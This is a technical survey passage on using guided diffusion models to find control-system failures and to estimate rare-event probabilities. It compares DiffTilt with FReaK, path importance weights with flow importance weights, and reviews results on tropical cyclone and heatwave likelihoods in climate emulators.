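Anyone who only wants to find failures can use an approximate tilt without knowing its weights, as long as they can check each candidate. Khandait and colleagues do this in DiffTilt. They train a diffusion model on pairs of control inputs and the resulting trajectories, then freeze it. A second network learns a score S from simulations of the real system. In each round, the algorithm generates several candidates by guided sampling, picks one with probability proportional to exp(βS), and runs its input in a simulator to see whether the system fails. It then uses the result to improve the score for the next round.

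DiffTilt was compared with FReaK, which fits a linear model to the system's dynamics and searches that model using linear programming. Two of the benchmarks come from an annual competition. One is an automatic transmission with ten specifications to violate, and the other is a line of five cars with six. DiffTilt could use up to 30 simulations after an initial batch of 4, 8 or 16, and each test was run ten times.

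FReaK found a violation of every transmission specification in every run, using 1.1 to 8.7 simulations on average. With 4,000 training examples and an initial batch of 16, DiffTilt never found violations of three specifications and succeeded in nine or ten runs on each of the other seven. Two of its failures involved gear changes, where the score is flat.

DiffTilt did better on the harder car specifications. On one that required every pair of neighbouring cars to keep their distance, it succeeded in all ten runs and averaged 18 simulations, compared with 110.5 for FReaK. On another it averaged 25 simulations, compared with 177 for FReaK, but succeeded in only three of ten runs. These averages cover only successful runs, and DiffTilt was limited to 46 simulations per run, so its averages could not have exceeded 46.

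In the third benchmark, a tractor with a trailer has to reach a goal position at the right angle. The specification is that it never does so, which means a successful manoeuvre counts as a failure. Both methods had 200 simulations after an initial batch of 16.

| Scenario | FReaK: successes in 10 runs | FReaK: mean simulations | DiffTilt: successes in 10 runs | DiffTilt: mean simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
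| No obstacles, loose tolerance | 8 | 98 | 10 | 20 |
| No obstacles, tight tolerance | 1 | 133 | 10 | 31 |
| One obstacle | 3 | 121 | 10 | 38 |
| Wide parking space | 10 | 27 | 10 | 56 |
| Narrow parking space | 10 | 51 | 10 | 47 |
| Random obstacles | 1 | 110 | 10 | 45 |

Part of this advantage comes from DiffTilt's score, which measures progress towards the goal along the whole trajectory. FReaK cannot represent such a score. The simulation counts also leave out DiffTilt's 4,000 training examples. With only 500, it never succeeded in two of the six scenarios. Training saves simulations overall only if engineers reuse the model for many specifications. In the car example, DiffTilt saved about 92 simulations, so it would take around 43 specifications to offset the 4,000 training examples.

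Khandait and colleagues chose β from a short pilot search, using 10 for the tractor, 20 for the transmission and 100 for the cars. Values above 100 made performance worse. All these experiments measure success in finding failures and do not estimate how probable a failure is, so they provide no evidence about how accurate such an estimate would be.

### Comparing the guided and unguided samplers

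We need importance weights to count failures. As with trained language models, the formula for the exact tilt does not apply, but we can use two other weights.

The first compares whole denoising paths. At each step, both samplers draw from normal distributions with the same variance v, and guidance shifts the mean by cg, where g is the guidance gradient and c depends on the step. If ε is the standard normal noise drawn at that step, then

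ln(unguided density / guided density) = −c²|g|²/(2v) − (c/√v) g·ε

Summing this over all steps gives the log-weight of the path. The sampler has already computed g and ε, so the weight needs no further network calls. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains Girsanov's theorem, the continuous-time version of this formula. *Guidance for twisted particle filter* (Lu and Wang, 2024) shows that the twisted samplers used for language models rely on the theorem's discrete form.

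The second weight uses a deterministic sampler, which adds no fresh noise, so each starting point leads to one finished sample. We can run this flow backwards from the finished sample x₀ to its starting noise x_T and compute

ln p(x₀) = ln p_T(x_T) + ∫ (divergence of the flow) dt

where p_T is the density of the starting noise and the divergence measures how quickly nearby paths spread apart. Doing this once with guidance and once without gives the two densities, and their ratio is the weight. The divergence has to be estimated with random probes, each of which requires differentiating through the network.

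The path formula requires fresh noise at each step, because a deterministic guided path has probability zero under the unguided sampler. The flow formula applies only to paths generated without fresh noise.

Many paths can lead to the same finished sample, and the average of their path weights is the ratio of the two densities at that sample. For a given sampler, path weights therefore vary at least as much as the density ratio. Subedi and colleagues compared flow weights with path weights on a mixture of seven normal distributions, using 1,000 samples to estimate a probability of 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. The relative error was 17% for flow weights and 21% for path weights. But the flow method needed about 3.5 times as many function calls, and its error was 35% when both methods used the same number of calls.

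Path weights are available at every step, so they also allow resampling during generation. Resampling followed by Markov chain moves reduced the error to 8%.

The error from flow weights also depends on the number of steps, because a backward run with few steps does not retrace the path that produced the sample. In a version of the test with exact guidance, flow weights overestimated the probability by 156% with 50 steps and by 15% with 500. Path weights were within 3% in both cases. With weaker guidance, the errors from flow weights fell to 43% and 4%.

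### The odds of a tropical cyclone

In *Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators*, Manshausen, Brenowitz and colleagues (2026) used flow weights to estimate how often a tropical cyclone occurs near Miami in September. Their model, Climate in a Bottle, generates states of the global atmosphere from sea surface temperatures, the date and the time of day. A separate classifier, trained on noisy states, estimates the probability of a cyclone at a chosen place, and its gradient guides the sampler.

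At the correct scale, this gradient gives samples conditioned on a cyclone. But the weights varied enormously at that scale, so the paper used a tenth of it, and only over the narrow range of noise levels at which cyclones take shape. This made cyclones about ten times as common. In a test with 704 samples for each setting, guiding over the whole denoising path gave useless estimates.

| Guidance | Estimated probability of a cyclone | Standard deviation of the log-weights (nats) |
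|---|---|---|
| None | 0.017 | – |
| Narrow range of noise levels | 0.020 | 3 |
| Whole path, same strength | 1.33 | 131 |
| Whole path, a tenth of that strength | 0.00097 | 203 |

In both whole-path runs, one sample dominated the estimate. About 98% of the variance came from the backward runs rather than the guidance term. Manshausen and colleagues suspect that guidance at low noise makes the backward runs unstable.

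The main validation compared 4,677 guided samples with the same number of unguided ones. The estimates agreed within two standard errors when a classifier probability of at least 0.2 counted as a cyclone, and within one at stricter thresholds. At the strictest threshold, 0.98, there were 38 detections with guidance and six without. The relative uncertainty was 34% with guidance and 41% without. With equal weights, the 38 detections would have given an uncertainty of about 16%, so the uneven weights removed most of the benefit of the extra detections.

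Each weighted sample took 33 times as long as an unguided one. Plain sampling would have reached 34% with about 1.5 times as many samples. The paper gives 2.25 times, which would be right for a reduction of one third, but the reduction from 41% to 34% is about a sixth. For events this rare, around one state in 800, plain sampling takes far less computing time, though weighted sampling should compare better for rarer events.

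The density of a single state is a poor indicator of how rare an extreme event is. In March 2022, part of Antarctica was 39°C warmer than normal for the time of year, yet a smaller model trained on output from Climate in a Bottle gave that state a density typical of the season.

### Rarer heatwaves

Subedi and colleagues tested path weights on rarer events, using a different climate model that generates monthly averages. They estimated the probability of an extremely hot July in the Pacific Northwest, and of one both hot and dry. Each run used 1,024 guided samples and 200 steps, with resampling but no Markov chain moves. The reference values came from about nine million unguided samples, which took roughly 370 GPU hours. The last column compares the computation used with what plain sampling would need for the same accuracy.

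| Event | Reference probability | Mean estimate / reference | Relative error of one run | Saving in computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | 10⁻³ | 0.98 | 8% | 34 times |
| Hot | 10⁻⁴ | 1.01 | 8% | 311 times |
| Hot | 10⁻⁵ | 1.05 | 13% | 1,246 times |
| Hot and dry | 3.1 × 10⁻³ | 0.97 | 7% | 9 times |
| Hot and dry | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.04 | 8% | 1,413 times |

These are the strongest results for guided diffusion models as estimators, because the reference values are independent of the guidance and precise enough to reveal an error of about 20%. The savings are less certain because they depend on the spread of only 16 runs. For the last row, the 95% interval is 854 to 2,551.

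In one run for dry Julys, an event with a probability of 10⁻⁴, copies of a single early sample made up most of the failures, and the estimate was 72% too high. That run alone reduced the computational saving for the event to a factor of 44. Guidance isn't worth using for common events. When the probability was 0.39, plain sampling had lower variance for the same amount of computation.

### Errors in the generative model

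Khandait and colleagues warn that a stronger tilt magnifies the generative model's errors, because it moves samples into high-scoring regions where the model had little training data. In DiffTilt, these errors mainly waste simulations. The simulator runs every selected input, so a badly predicted trajectory cannot be mistaken for a real failure.

A probability estimate has no such protection. Suppose the true score is standard normal but the model gives it a standard deviation of 1.05. The model then overestimates the probability of a score of 5 or more by a factor of 3.3, and of 10 or more by a factor of about 110. Ordinary samples would barely reveal the error, and a comparison with unguided sampling would not reveal it at all, because both estimates come from the same model.

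Climate models built this way have errors in their tails. Legasa, Doury and colleagues found in *Regional Climate Model Emulation with Diffusion Approaches* (2026) that diffusion models reproduced climate averages well, but their range of outcomes missed some extreme rainfall. The published version of Climate in a Bottle produced too few cyclones. Manshausen and colleagues corrected this by averaging the network's parameters over training. The estimates then agreed with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, though the model still produced high winds near Miami too rarely. The 39 Septembers of ERA5 contained only five detections at the strictest cyclone threshold, and states six hours apart can belong to the same storm.
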